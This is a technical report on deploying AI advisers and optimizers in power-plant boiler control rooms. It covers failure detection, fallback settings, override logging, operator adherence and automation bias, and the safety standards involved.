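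Engineers call a handover without a jump "bumpless transfer". *UFC 3-430-11*, a US military design standard for boiler controls, requires it in both directions between automatic and manual control. The usual method is tracking, in which an inactive controller continually copies the value in use. Suppose an operator has moved a damper by hand to 55%, while the automatic controller's last output was 42%. With tracking, the controller starts from 55% when the operator switches back to automatic and adjusts from there, so the damper doesn't jump to 42%. Cross Company's *How Do Burner Combustion Control Systems Work?*, a supplier's guide, recommends tracking for nearly everything in a boiler's combustion controls. An optimizer also needs tracking so that it starts from the current biases when an operator switches it back on.

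Tracking can itself cause a failure. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, analyses 22 possible faults in the controller of a valve that feeds water to a nuclear plant's steam generator. In one of them, a signal to the main computer falsely indicates that the valve is under manual control. The computer starts tracking and sends the controller's own output back to it. The valve then stays where it is, without effective automatic control, even though no operator has taken over.

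When operators enter the adviser's recommendations manually, no transfer of control is needed because they are already in control. But the values they accepted remain in the DCS after the adviser is switched off, and there may be many of them, such as 20 biases entered during a shift. The adviser's software should keep a list of these values and the ones they replaced, stored where operators can read it even when the adviser is down.

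### Detecting a dead adviser and old advice

A heartbeat is a signal that keeps changing as long as the sender is working. For example, the adviser's computer could add one to a counter every ten seconds. If the counter has not changed for 30 seconds, the DCS blocks new changes from the adviser and alerts the operator.

The counter should advance only if the whole calculation is working. If a separate small program runs the counter, it can keep counting after the policy has stopped. A status light was similarly misleading at the Perry nuclear plant in 2007. It showed that a power supply in the feedwater control system was normal, although the supply could no longer carry its full load. When a second supply failed, the feedwater pumps tripped and the reactor shut down.

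If the adviser keeps running but stops receiving data from the DCS, its checks for old and frozen readings should catch the failure. The NRC lists a similar case at the St. Lucie plant in 2006, when a loss of signal left displays static. Its guidelines suggest showing the date and time on a screen so that users can see whether the screen is still updating.

Operators may not notice a failure that the system only displays. Five of the 22 faults in the feedwater controller caused a loss of automatic control that required the operator to take over. Information about all five appeared somewhere in the control room, but none set off an alarm. Eight of the other 17 faults produced no indication. The NRC recommends an alarm when operators have to act immediately, and a lesser alert otherwise. An adviser that stops working in advisory mode therefore needs only a message, while a closed-loop system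 that stops during a load change may need an alarm. At Antelope Valley, alarms for failed communication appear on the operators' screen.

A heartbeat doesn't protect against old advice from an adviser that is still running. Removing expired numbers from the screen helps, but the DCS should also refuse any attempt to accept them. The advice's age should be measured from the oldest reading the policy used. If that reading is from 14:28 and the calculation finishes at 14:32, advice with a ten-minute life expires at 14:38, not 14:42.

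### Choosing a state to fall back to

When an optimizer or controller fails, the plant can hold the last value or return to a standard one. The feedwater controller in NRC's analysis does both, depending on the fault. If its output to the valve falls to zero, the valve starts to close. A backup controller detects the failure, switches to manual control and restores the last good output. The operator then has to control the valve. If the signal for the water-level setpoint falls to zero, the computers use a built-in setpoint and automatic control continues.

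Letting a failed signal fall to zero is usually worse than either. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006, heavy network traffic made the speed signal for the pumps that circulate water through the reactor drop to zero. The flow fell, and the reactor had to shut down.

*UFC 3-430-11* specifies holding the last output, switching to manual and raising an alarm if a controller fails without a backup. Holding the last output is sensible at steady load, because that value was right a moment ago, but it can be dangerous when conditions are changing. *A complex DCS quandary* (Control, 2024) describes a refinery heater whose temperature went above the measurable range during start-up. The controller treated the reading as bad, switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the switch during the busy start-up, and the heater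 nearly burned out.

### Losing data during a load change

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of fallback matters for a boiler. A unit reduces its load from 500 to 400 megawatts at 5 megawatts a minute. The boiler needs proportionally more air at low load, so the standard curve raises the oxygen setpoint from 3.0% to 3.8%. The optimizer has applied a bias of −0.4 points to this setpoint. At minute 5, the optimizer stops receiving data, so its calculation and heartbeat signal stop. The DCS has a one-minute timeout and detects the failure at minute 6.

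The table compares three fallbacks. The first holds the setpoint, the second holds the bias while the curve continues to follow the load, and the third removes the bias over ten minutes.

| Minute | Load (MW) | Standard curve | Hold the setpoint | Hold the bias | Remove the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.00% | 2.60% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| 6 | 470 | 3.24% | 2.84% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| 11 | 445 | 3.44% | 2.84% | 3.04% | 3.24% |
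| 16 | 420 | 3.64% | 2.84% | 3.24% | 3.64% |
| 20 | 400 | 3.80% | 2.84% | 3.40% | 3.80% |

Holding the setpoint leaves the oxygen almost a full point below the standard curve at the end of the load change, which could produce a lot of carbon monoxide. Holding the bias is much better, but the optimizer chose −0.4 for a load of about 500 megawatts, and that bias may be too large at 400. Removing the bias is the safest choice here because it returns the boiler to settings engineers have already approved for low load. At steady load, holding the bias for a few minutes would be reasonable, since the data may soon return.

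The same problem can occur in advisory mode if an operator carried out the advice by entering a fixed setpoint. A setpoint of 2.6% stays at 2.6% throughout the load change. The adviser can't correct it, and its recommendations have disappeared from the screen. If the operator entered a bias instead, the bias stays and the setpoint continues to follow the curve, so the plant should have operators enter advice as biases wherever a standard curve exists. The message about the lost data should list the fixed values still in force, for example: "No advice since 14:05. Oxygen setpoint still fixed at 2.6%; standard value is now 3.2%."

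The DCS should also cancel any approved moves that have not started. If it has moved only one of two linked controls, it should follow a sequence engineers have tested for that case, which may make the second move or undo the first. When the data return, the optimizer should stay off until the load is steady and an operator switches it on again. Otherwise an unreliable connection could repeatedly add and remove the bias.

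### What the override record should contain

A record of operators' responses helps engineers find wrong limits, faulty sensors and situations in which the policy gives poor advice. It should cover acceptances as well as overrides, because the number of rejections means little without the total. The software can fill in almost everything itself. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
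|---|---|
| Time | Advice shown at 14:32; response at 14:34 |
| Plant state | 248 megawatts and steady; carbon monoxide 30 parts per million; all mills running |
| Advice | Lower oxygen from 3.2% to 2.7%, first step 3.1%; version of the policy |
| Action taken | Rejected; setpoint left at 3.2% |
| Reason | Mill about to go out of service |

The field that records the operator's action needs more options than "accepted" and "rejected". Operators may carry out part of the advice, accept it and reverse it later, or not respond before it expires. A recommendation may expire because the operator disagreed, was busy or never saw it, so expiry should not count as a rejection. The field also needs a separate option for advice that the software withdrew.

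Users of Baldwin's software could "close" an item either because it did not matter or because someone had fixed the problem. A count of closed items therefore combines advice that people dismissed with advice they acted on, and readers could tell the two apart only from the comments.

When operators enter changes by hand, the software must infer their response to a recommendation from later changes in the DCS. If the policy recommends moving a damper from 45% to 52% and the operator moves it to 50%, the operator has made (50 − 45)/(52 − 45) = 71% of the recommended change. But the operator may have moved the damper for another reason, so the record should mark such responses as inferred.

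### When reasons become a burden

The operator's reason is often the most useful field in an override record, because it may contain something that no sensor measures. It is also the only field that takes the operator's time. Suppose an adviser updates 30 settings every ten minutes and the operator rejects ten of them. If each rejection requires a reason, the operator has to give 720 reasons in a 12-hour shift, which takes two hours at ten seconds each.

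Few operators would carefully record a reason for each override. They would probably choose the first reason on the list, or "other", and the record would look complete but contain almost no information. They might also accept advice they doubt to avoid having to explain an override, which would be worse than an empty field because the form would then be changing how the plant runs.

Baldwin's forms were better suited to infrequent advice. To silence an item, a user entered a duration, a priority and a comment. To specify a repair, the user filled in six fields, including a likely cause from a menu and the timing of the work. Filling in these forms is reasonable for an equipment problem that takes days to solve but would be unworkable for damper positions that change every few minutes.

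When advice is frequent, the software should ask for a reason only when the answer is likely to be useful, such as when an operator switches off the whole system or rejects the same move for the third time. One reason can cover a group of moves and apply until conditions change, so an operator who reports a sticking damper doesn't have to report it again ten minutes later. The software can also ask about a random sample of the remaining rejections. Sampling one in twenty would reduce the 720 requests to 36.

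A short menu with an optional comment is enough to record most reasons for an override. Operators should be able to leave the reason blank, since a missing reason is less misleading than a false one. Engineers can check whether the answers are meaningful by changing the order of the menu from time to time. If the most common answer is always whichever item comes first, operators are choosing it without reading the menu, and the plant should ask fewer questions.

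## How operators follow, reject and over-rely on advice

Operators follow some recommendations and ignore others, so the plant can perform quite differently than it would under the trained policy alone. DeepThermal's training assumes that every recommended change is made. If operators make only half of them, the plant may not get half the benefit, and it can even run worse than it did without an adviser. Operators who follow every recommendation, however, will also carry out the mistaken ones.

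### When partly followed advice is worse than none

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a person's response to advice with one number, the adherence level θ. At each decision, the person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit.

Habit here is a complete policy. It includes what the person would do in situations that rarely come up.

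Their example has five states:

- State 1 is the start. It pays nothing and leads to State 2 or State 3.
- State 2 pays 0.1 and State 3 pays nothing. Both lead to State 4 or State 5.
- State 4 pays 1 at every step from then on, and State 5 pays nothing. Neither has an exit.

The person habitually goes from State 1 to State 3 and then to State 4. They would go from State 2 to State 5, but they never reach State 2 by habit. The advice is to go from State 1 to State 2, collect the 0.1, and continue to State 4. The advice for State 3 is to go to State 5, which is a mistake, but it does no harm if the person follows all the advice, because they then never visit State 3.

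With a discount factor of 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before. Reaching State 4 after two steps is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5, so habit alone returns 0.5. The advice adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, for a total of 0.55.

At 90% adherence, the person follows the advice at both steps 81% of the time and habit at both steps 1% of the time. Both routes end in State 4. In the other 18%, the person switches between them halfway and ends in State 5. The return is 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.455, less than with no advice. The last column of the table uses advice recalculated for each adherence level, using a method explained below.

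| Adherence | Return with the original advice | Return with recalculated advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.524 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The mixture does worse than either policy because each policy's second step suits only its own first step. Something similar could happen on a boiler. A policy might run the furnace with unusually little oxygen at high load, then open certain dampers early when the load starts to fall. An operator who accepts the low oxygen but handles the load change in the usual way is following a routine that is safe only with more air. The problem is the same as with moves that are safe only in combination, except that here the moves happen at different times.

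Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring adherence can be arbitrarily large at any adherence level between 0% and 100%, but their proof constructs a special case for each level. Their model of machine maintenance, in which the owner either repairs the machine or waits at each step, gives a better idea of ordinary losses. If the owner's habit is never to repair, advice that ignores adherence returns up to 13.34% less than the best possible advice, although the loss disappears once adherence reaches 88%. If the owner at least repairs a broken machine, the loss is no more than about 0.5% when adherence is above 35% and at most 4.01% when it is lower. The loss therefore depends on how badly people's habits work in the situations the advice leads to.

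A mixture can also be better than both policies. If State 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, both second steps that were mistakes become correct. Following the advice half the time then returns 0.775, compared with 0.50 for habit and 0.55 for the advice. This can happen only when the advice is not optimal. A boiler policy trained on incomplete measurements is likely to have that flaw, but a plant can't count on its operators' habits to correct the policy's errors.

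### Calculating advice for a given adherence

If engineers know roughly how often operators follow advice, they can include this in the calculation:

1. Estimate from the log what operators did in each state before they had an adviser.
2. Estimate θ from the record of their responses.
3. Give each state a value that allows for both possibilities: *V*(*s*) = θ × [the highest *q*(*s*, *a*) for any action *a*] + (1 − θ) × *q*(*s*, habit). Here *q* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
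4. Solve for *V* with any standard method for Markov decision processes, and recommend the action with the highest *q* in each state.

At 95% adherence in the five-state example, this calculation changes only the recommendation for State 3, which is now to move to State 4, because someone who sometimes follows habit will sometimes be in State 3. An adviser for a boiler likewise needs sound advice for conditions that its own advice would never have led to. Below 90% adherence, the calculation recommends what people already do.

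Advice calculated this way never does worse than habit, and its return never falls as adherence rises. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if engineers know the adherence level θ only as a range, using the lowest plausible value gives the best worst-case return. These results assume that the models of the plant and of the operators' habits are correct.

A single θ describes operators crudely when they receive 30 to 50 values at once, because they may accept only some of them or move a damper only part of the way. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more general model for advice such as thermostat setpoints and irrigation volumes. The model assigns each action the person might take a probability that depends on the recommendation and the state of the system.

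Advisory software should recommend the value the plant wants, even when a model like this predicts that operators will make only part of the change. If operators usually make 70% of a recommended change, the software would have to compensate by recommending 55% to get a damper moved from 45% to 52%. An operator who enters exactly 55% would then overshoot, and operators who notice the exaggeration would have a good reason to discount the advice even more. The plant should instead use what it knows about adherence to decide when to give advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) develops a method of this kind, in which the software can withhold advice and learns to give it only at critical moments.

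Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, presents an algorithm that learns the adherence level while the system is in use. But adherence is hard to measure, because when the advice matches what the operator would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether they followed it. Suppose 60 of 100 recommendations match the present setting and operators carry out 20 of the other 40. Counting all 100 gives an adherence of 80%, while counting only those that required a change gives 50%. The second figure is the useful one, and it needs regular updating because operators' trust changes with experience.

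How often operators follow advice does not change which advice is best if an action affects only the immediate reward and not the next state. This is fairly close to true of a boiler at steady load, so an adviser used only at steady load mainly needs to keep linked moves together. For load changes, where one move affects the next, engineers should at least simulate the policy with operators following 50%, 70% and 90% of its advice. If the result at any of these levels is worse than past practice, the policy is not ready for advisory mode.

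### How often people override advice

Some of the clearest figures on overrides come from a retailer of car parts. In a field experiment there by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarize, merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations from a data-driven tool, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides lowered profits for products in decline but raised them for products whose sales were growing. A likely explanation is that the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants had better information about them than the tool had.

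Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, describe software that recommends transfers between company accounts for staff to review. Daily adoption of the recommendations averaged 23.92% before the launch of a new model and 73.93% over 135 days afterwards. The researchers warn that a before-and-after comparison can't show that the new model caused the increase. The company couldn't test the model on some accounts and keep the rest for comparison, because transfers link all of them. Power plants have the same difficulty, because operators can't use an adviser on only half of a furnace.

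These adoption figures are weighted by the amount of money transferred, so they don't show what share of recommendations staff accepted. If staff accept one transfer of $9 million and reject nine of $100,000 each, adoption is 91% by amount but 10% by number. At a plant, counting every recommendation equally gives a damper move worth almost nothing the same weight as an oxygen change that provides most of the saving. A plant should therefore report adherence both by number and by expected benefit.

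Higher adoption also doesn't prove that the advice is good. The paper estimates an 8.25% gain in net income, but that estimate comes from a test on past data, using a different model from the one staff used. The share of settings enabled at Baldwin similarly measured permission rather than benefit.

### Why operators refuse

Operators make the plant run better when they reject advice because of something the policy doesn't know, but usually make it run worse when they reject advice out of habit. At Alibaba's warehouses, software recommended a box size for each order without allowing for items that fold or compress (Sun et al., 2022; also described by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet). Workers who could see the items sometimes corrected the software by choosing smaller boxes. In other cases, they chose larger boxes than it recommended, possibly because these were easier to pack, which saved effort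 at the company's expense.

Operators also reject advice out of distrust. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but are more willing to use one if they can modify its output a little, which advisory mode already allows.

Distrust can also last because it prevents the experience that would correct it. An operator who always refuses to lower the oxygen never finds out whether carbon monoxide would have stayed low. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically that even a fully rational person in this position may overrule a good machine indefinitely. A small trial step, with the result shown beside the prediction, would give the operator some evidence.

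The table lists patterns that engineers could look for in the override record and then discuss with the operators, since one pattern can have several causes.

| Likely reason | Pattern in the record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | All shifts refuse advice about the same equipment or in the same conditions | Add the missing information, or withhold the advice in those conditions |
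| Different priorities | Operators refuse moves that save fuel but bring the unit closer to a limit | Review the weights and the limit |
| Effort | Refusals rise when operators are busy, especially for small moves | Recommend fewer and larger moves |
| Distrust | Refusals of all kinds rise after a visible error | Explain the error and suggest small trial steps |
| Habit | Some operators return to the same values whatever the conditions | Show them results from other shifts |

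Alibaba changed the recommended box for orders where its packing workers were more likely than not to overrule the software. This cut overrides by 19.3%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Pressing workers to follow the original recommendations would have stopped them from correcting the software's errors, so a plant should not set operators a target for how often they follow advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

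People often rely too much on automation, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A person can follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the software did not point it out (an error of omission).

Adherence alone can't reveal errors of commission, because it rises when operators accept good advice and also when they accept bad advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends testing both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. In this invented test, two operators each receive 20 recommendations, of which four are wrong:

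| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Good advice accepted | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Operator A looks better when judged by adherence but would have made three harmful moves. Operator B made none but missed four savings, and on a boiler missed savings usually cost much less than harmful moves.

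*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured how often people follow wrong advice in simulated process control. In the study, 56 engineering students learned to run the life-support system of a space capsule, where valves could block, leak or stick and sensors could fail. The students had to find the cause of each fault, order a repair and control the system by hand during the one-minute repair. They also did two smaller tasks at the same time.

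The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. One group of 14 had no help. The other three groups had an automatic aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. The experimenters had told these groups that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

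| Group | What the aid did | Students who misdiagnosed the final fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the actions to take, which the students carried out | 7 of 14 |
| Automatic | Carried out the actions itself once the student agreed | 5 of 14 |

The middle form of help, a diagnosis with a list of actions, is the most like a control adviser. Students with this aid carried out every action themselves, yet half of them still followed the wrong diagnosis, which shows that entering changes by hand doesn't guarantee that an operator has thought about them. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that one was safer than another.

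Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error did. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log entry showing that an operator opened the right trend graph is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the advice properly.

The aid was still useful overall. With correct advice, the students diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for the group without help. When the aid was wrong, the figures were 57% and 93%. If *p* is the share of faults that the aid gets wrong, the two groups would do equally well when

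(1 − *p*) × 1.00 + *p* × 0.57 = (1 − *p*) × 0.91 + *p* × 0.93,

which gives *p* = 0.2. By this measure, the aid helps as long as it is wrong less than one time in five. The calculation is rough, because people would probably become more careful with an aid that often failed. It also counts all errors equally, while one wrong move on a boiler can cost more than hundreds of good ones save.

Studies in other fields also found that good advice improved performance and bad advice worsened it. Manzey and colleagues review an experiment in which software helped pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots did better with the software when it was right but worse than with no software when it was wrong, and the harm was greater if it recommended an action than if it only described the icing. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports a study in which people judged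 whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, even when the data shown alongside contradicted the prediction.

### Missing what the adviser misses

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. This is a particular risk with a combustion adviser, because it covers only part of an operator's job. If every value on its screen is blue, the settings are close to what the policy recommends, but a coal feeder may still be about to fail. Operators could easily take an all-blue screen as a sign that the whole unit is working properly, so training should make clear what the adviser doesn't monitor.

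### Losing skill

Operators who rely on an adviser may become worse at finding good settings themselves. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) reviews research and concludes that aids can improve immediate results while weakening people's ability to work alone. It also cites experiments in which people repeated an AI system's biases in later decisions made without it. Operators at Google's data centres learned better practices from their adviser, but operators can evidently learn bad ones too.

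Manzey and colleagues removed the aid for the last of the five blocks. Students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level in range much better than in the first block. Those whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse than at the start, after only two hours with the aid. None of the three groups became significantly worse at diagnosing faults.

This result suggests that people keep the skills they continue to use. In advisory mode, operators still enter settings and watch the boiler respond, so those skills should last. They get less practice at deciding what the settings should be, which they will need to do if the adviser fails during a load change. A two-hour experiment can't show how much of that skill operators keep after a year or two.

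### Experiments in control rooms

Experiments with real control-room tasks are less informative about wrong advice than the student experiment. In 1991, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested a rule-based diagnostic system with nuclear operators on a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that the system improved the quality of the operators' diagnoses. Newer diagnostic models perform well on their own, but *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that there is still little discussion of how to present the models' results to operators.

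The largest recent experiment used a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Experiment data* describes 92 participants in four groups, who each handled three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The groups had different combinations of alarm ranking, paper or on-screen procedures, and an AI system that recommended actions. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared the heart rate, skin temperature, skin conductance and pupil size of 41 participants with and without AI support. These measurements can show how much strain people are under, but not whether they would catch a mistake.

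Eye trackers and electrode caps are too intrusive for daily work, so *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used the simulator's ordinary logs of process data and operator actions to predict whether a person would respond correctly to an alarm. Plants already store similar data in their historians.

The best recent study of working operators comes from TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands. Its GridOptions tool recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based advisers in a grid control room. The tool presents several strategies with evidence for and against each, and the operator chooses one and carries it out.

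Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed all of them without help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed more assistance. Scores averaged 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three operators also rated the tool after using it more freely. They rated its usability as excellent and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had chosen two of the three because they did very well in the first round.

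The results show that experienced operators can learn to use such a tool and like it. As Viebahn and colleagues point out, the study could not measure over-reliance because no task included poor advice from the AI. They also suggest testing the tool with operators who trust it less and in more stressful situations. Offering several options may well make operators think harder than a single recommendation would, but the study did not compare the two.

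### How far students and simulators carry over

The share of students who followed wrong advice is probably not a good estimate for experienced operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. The studies that tested experts on their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's answers carefully.

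Operators have strong reasons to check the advice, and they know their boiler. Experience also makes them confident in their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites evidence that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with it, and that people follow a system more when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

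Other differences point the opposite way. The students received a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, while an operator may see thousands of good recommendations before a bad one. The students also knew each time that a fault had occurred, because an alarm went off, whereas a bad recommendation for a damper comes without an alarm, among dozens of good ones. The pilots in the icing experiment followed wrong advice even though they were trained professionals.

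The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The question matters more as control rooms get busier. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) expect renewable energy to make congestion more frequent and safety margins narrower in electricity grids.

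Plant managers can reasonably assume that some operators will sometimes accept wrong advice, even after seeing the right data. To find out how often this happens, managers have to test their own operators on the plant's simulator.

### Explanations and confidence

Explanations meant to help operators judge advice can make them more willing to accept it, whether it is good or bad. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this effect in an experiment cited by *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. People's decisions were no more accurate with explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

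According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the AI's output takes much less effort than solving the problem alone. If the AI recommends a lower oxygen setpoint, a graph of carbon monoxide after each earlier change in the setpoint lets the operator check the advice within seconds. A statement that less heat will leave through the stack makes the advice sound reasonable but doesn't help the operator check it, because the same is true of almost any cut in oxygen, including a dangerous one.

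The benefit of showing the AI's confidence is less certain. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the people without explanations also saw the AI's confidence, so comparing them with the people who had explanations can't show whether seeing it helped. A confidence figure can help only if it is accurate, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations marked "90%" turn out well. A wrong sensor reading can make the AI confident in a bad recommendation, and showing the figure then makes matters worse. Engineers should compare stated confidence with results in shadow mode before operators see it.

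In a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If operators could accept advice with one button but had to give reasons for refusing it, wrong advice would be easier to accept than to reject. Manual entry has the opposite bias, because following advice takes more work than ignoring it.

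### Deciding first, and practising without the adviser

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Operators can't do this for dozens of settings every ten minutes. But the screen could occasionally hide the recommendation for one important setting, such as the oxygen setpoint, until the operator has chosen whether to raise, lower or keep it. Doing this once an hour would take perhaps a minute or two per shift.

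The answers show what operators would have done without advice, so engineers could also use them to separate real adherence from agreement that would have happened anyway. Over several months, the answers would show whether operators' own choices are getting better or worse.

Regular shifts without the adviser are a more direct way to maintain skill. The student experiment supports this only indirectly, since it showed that people improved at what they kept doing but did not test practice as a remedy. A 12-hour shift without the adviser wastes only about $540 of coal, at the earlier estimate of $45 an hour for a 600-megawatt unit. These shifts should include some load changes, because operators make few decisions at constant load. Rare situations, such as losing the adviser during a load change, are better practised on a simulator.

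### Drills with deliberately wrong advice

Warnings alone did not protect the students from the wrong diagnosis. Seeing the aid fail seems to work better. Manzey and colleagues summarize earlier experiments with a similar life-support simulator, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, failures of the aid affected people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did.

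A plant can provide this experience on a training simulator, where a wrong move does no damage. The errors should resemble ones the adviser could make, such as advice based on an oxygen probe that reads too high, or a coal increase without the matching air. After each drill, the instructor should show the operator which reading contradicted the advice. Many of the students had already looked at the right readings, so they needed practice interpreting them more than a reminder to look.

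If half the advice in a simulator drill is wrong, operators may learn to reject good advice in the control room. Most recommendations in a drill should be correct, and the instructor should record both when operators accept wrong advice and when they reject good advice, as in the test of operators A and B. The same drills can later form part of an acceptance test.

Plants can learn little about an individual operator from a single drill. An operator who follows one in three wrong recommendations still has a (2/3)⁴ ≈ 20% chance of rejecting all four in a drill. Ten such operators would face 40 wrong recommendations and follow about 13, which is enough to show that the crew has a problem. Plants should therefore combine results across the crew and repeat the drills, especially after long periods in which the adviser has made no visible mistakes.

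## What safety standards, law and regulators require

Before a plant puts an adviser in its control room, it has to establish whether the adviser is part of a safety function, who is responsible when an operator acts on its advice, what the plant must record, and when it must switch the adviser off. Of the documents that deal with these questions, the European Union's AI Act is law, while the most practical one for control rooms is voluntary. Safety standards usually bind a plant through a regulator, an insurer or a contract.

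That document is guidance on AI in "operational technology", the computers that run physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, published it with seven other agencies in December 2025. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty. It mainly covers machine learning and language models, but plants can also apply it to older statistical methods, so it is as relevant to a regression model with an optimizer as to DeepThermal.

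### Safety functions and the standards for them

A safety function is an action that equipment must take to prevent an accident, such as the fuel cut-off in a boiler's protection system. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that perform such functions. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, including non-nuclear power stations.

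Under both standards, engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause an accident without protection and decide how much lower that frequency must be. They then give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it has to act. Each higher level divides those figures by ten, so a level 3 function may fail in 0.01% to 0.1%.

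A learned policy is a poor candidate for a safety function. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 tests in a row without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare in a plant's log. The standards also expect engineers to trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test, but engineers can't trace requirements to the weights of a neural network. The software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above.

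Newer standards are still being written. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A three-part specification with the same title is to follow. Part 1, on requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. Part 3, on examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. A plant should therefore ask any supplier who advertises compliance with these documents which version they mean.

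For now, plants leave safety functions to separate equipment with its own sensors and simple, fixed logic. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes this arrangement for a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the danger. A conventional safety controller carries out the emergency shutdown independently. The paper uses a scheme of six usage levels. Level A1 is for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system. Level D is for AI outside the safety function that has no effect on it, because engineers have separated the two and limited what the AI can do. The designers put their system at level D, which lets them keep updating the model while it is in use.

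An efficiency adviser that moves the boiler closer to its limits fits level C better than level D. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D requires that the AI has no effect on the safety function, which is harder to show than that the adviser writes nothing to the protection system.

### More demands on the protection system

Each occasion on which a safety function has to act is called a demand. For a single hazard, roughly,

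accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the protection fails on demand.

An adviser with no connection to the protection system can't change the probability that the system fails when needed, but it can increase how often the system is needed. Operators usually keep some distance from a limit, which uses extra fuel. A policy that maximizes efficiency will tend to remove that margin.

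Suppose the highest furnace pressure in each hour is normally distributed, with an average four standard deviations below the trip point. The pressure would then reach the trip point about 0.28 times a year. If following the adviser's recommendations moves the average half a standard deviation closer, it would do so about 2.0 times a year. If the protection system fails once in 200 demands, the expected time between accidents falls from about 720 years to about 98. Real pressures have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so these figures are only illustrative, but a small shift towards a limit can greatly increase the number of demands on the protection system.

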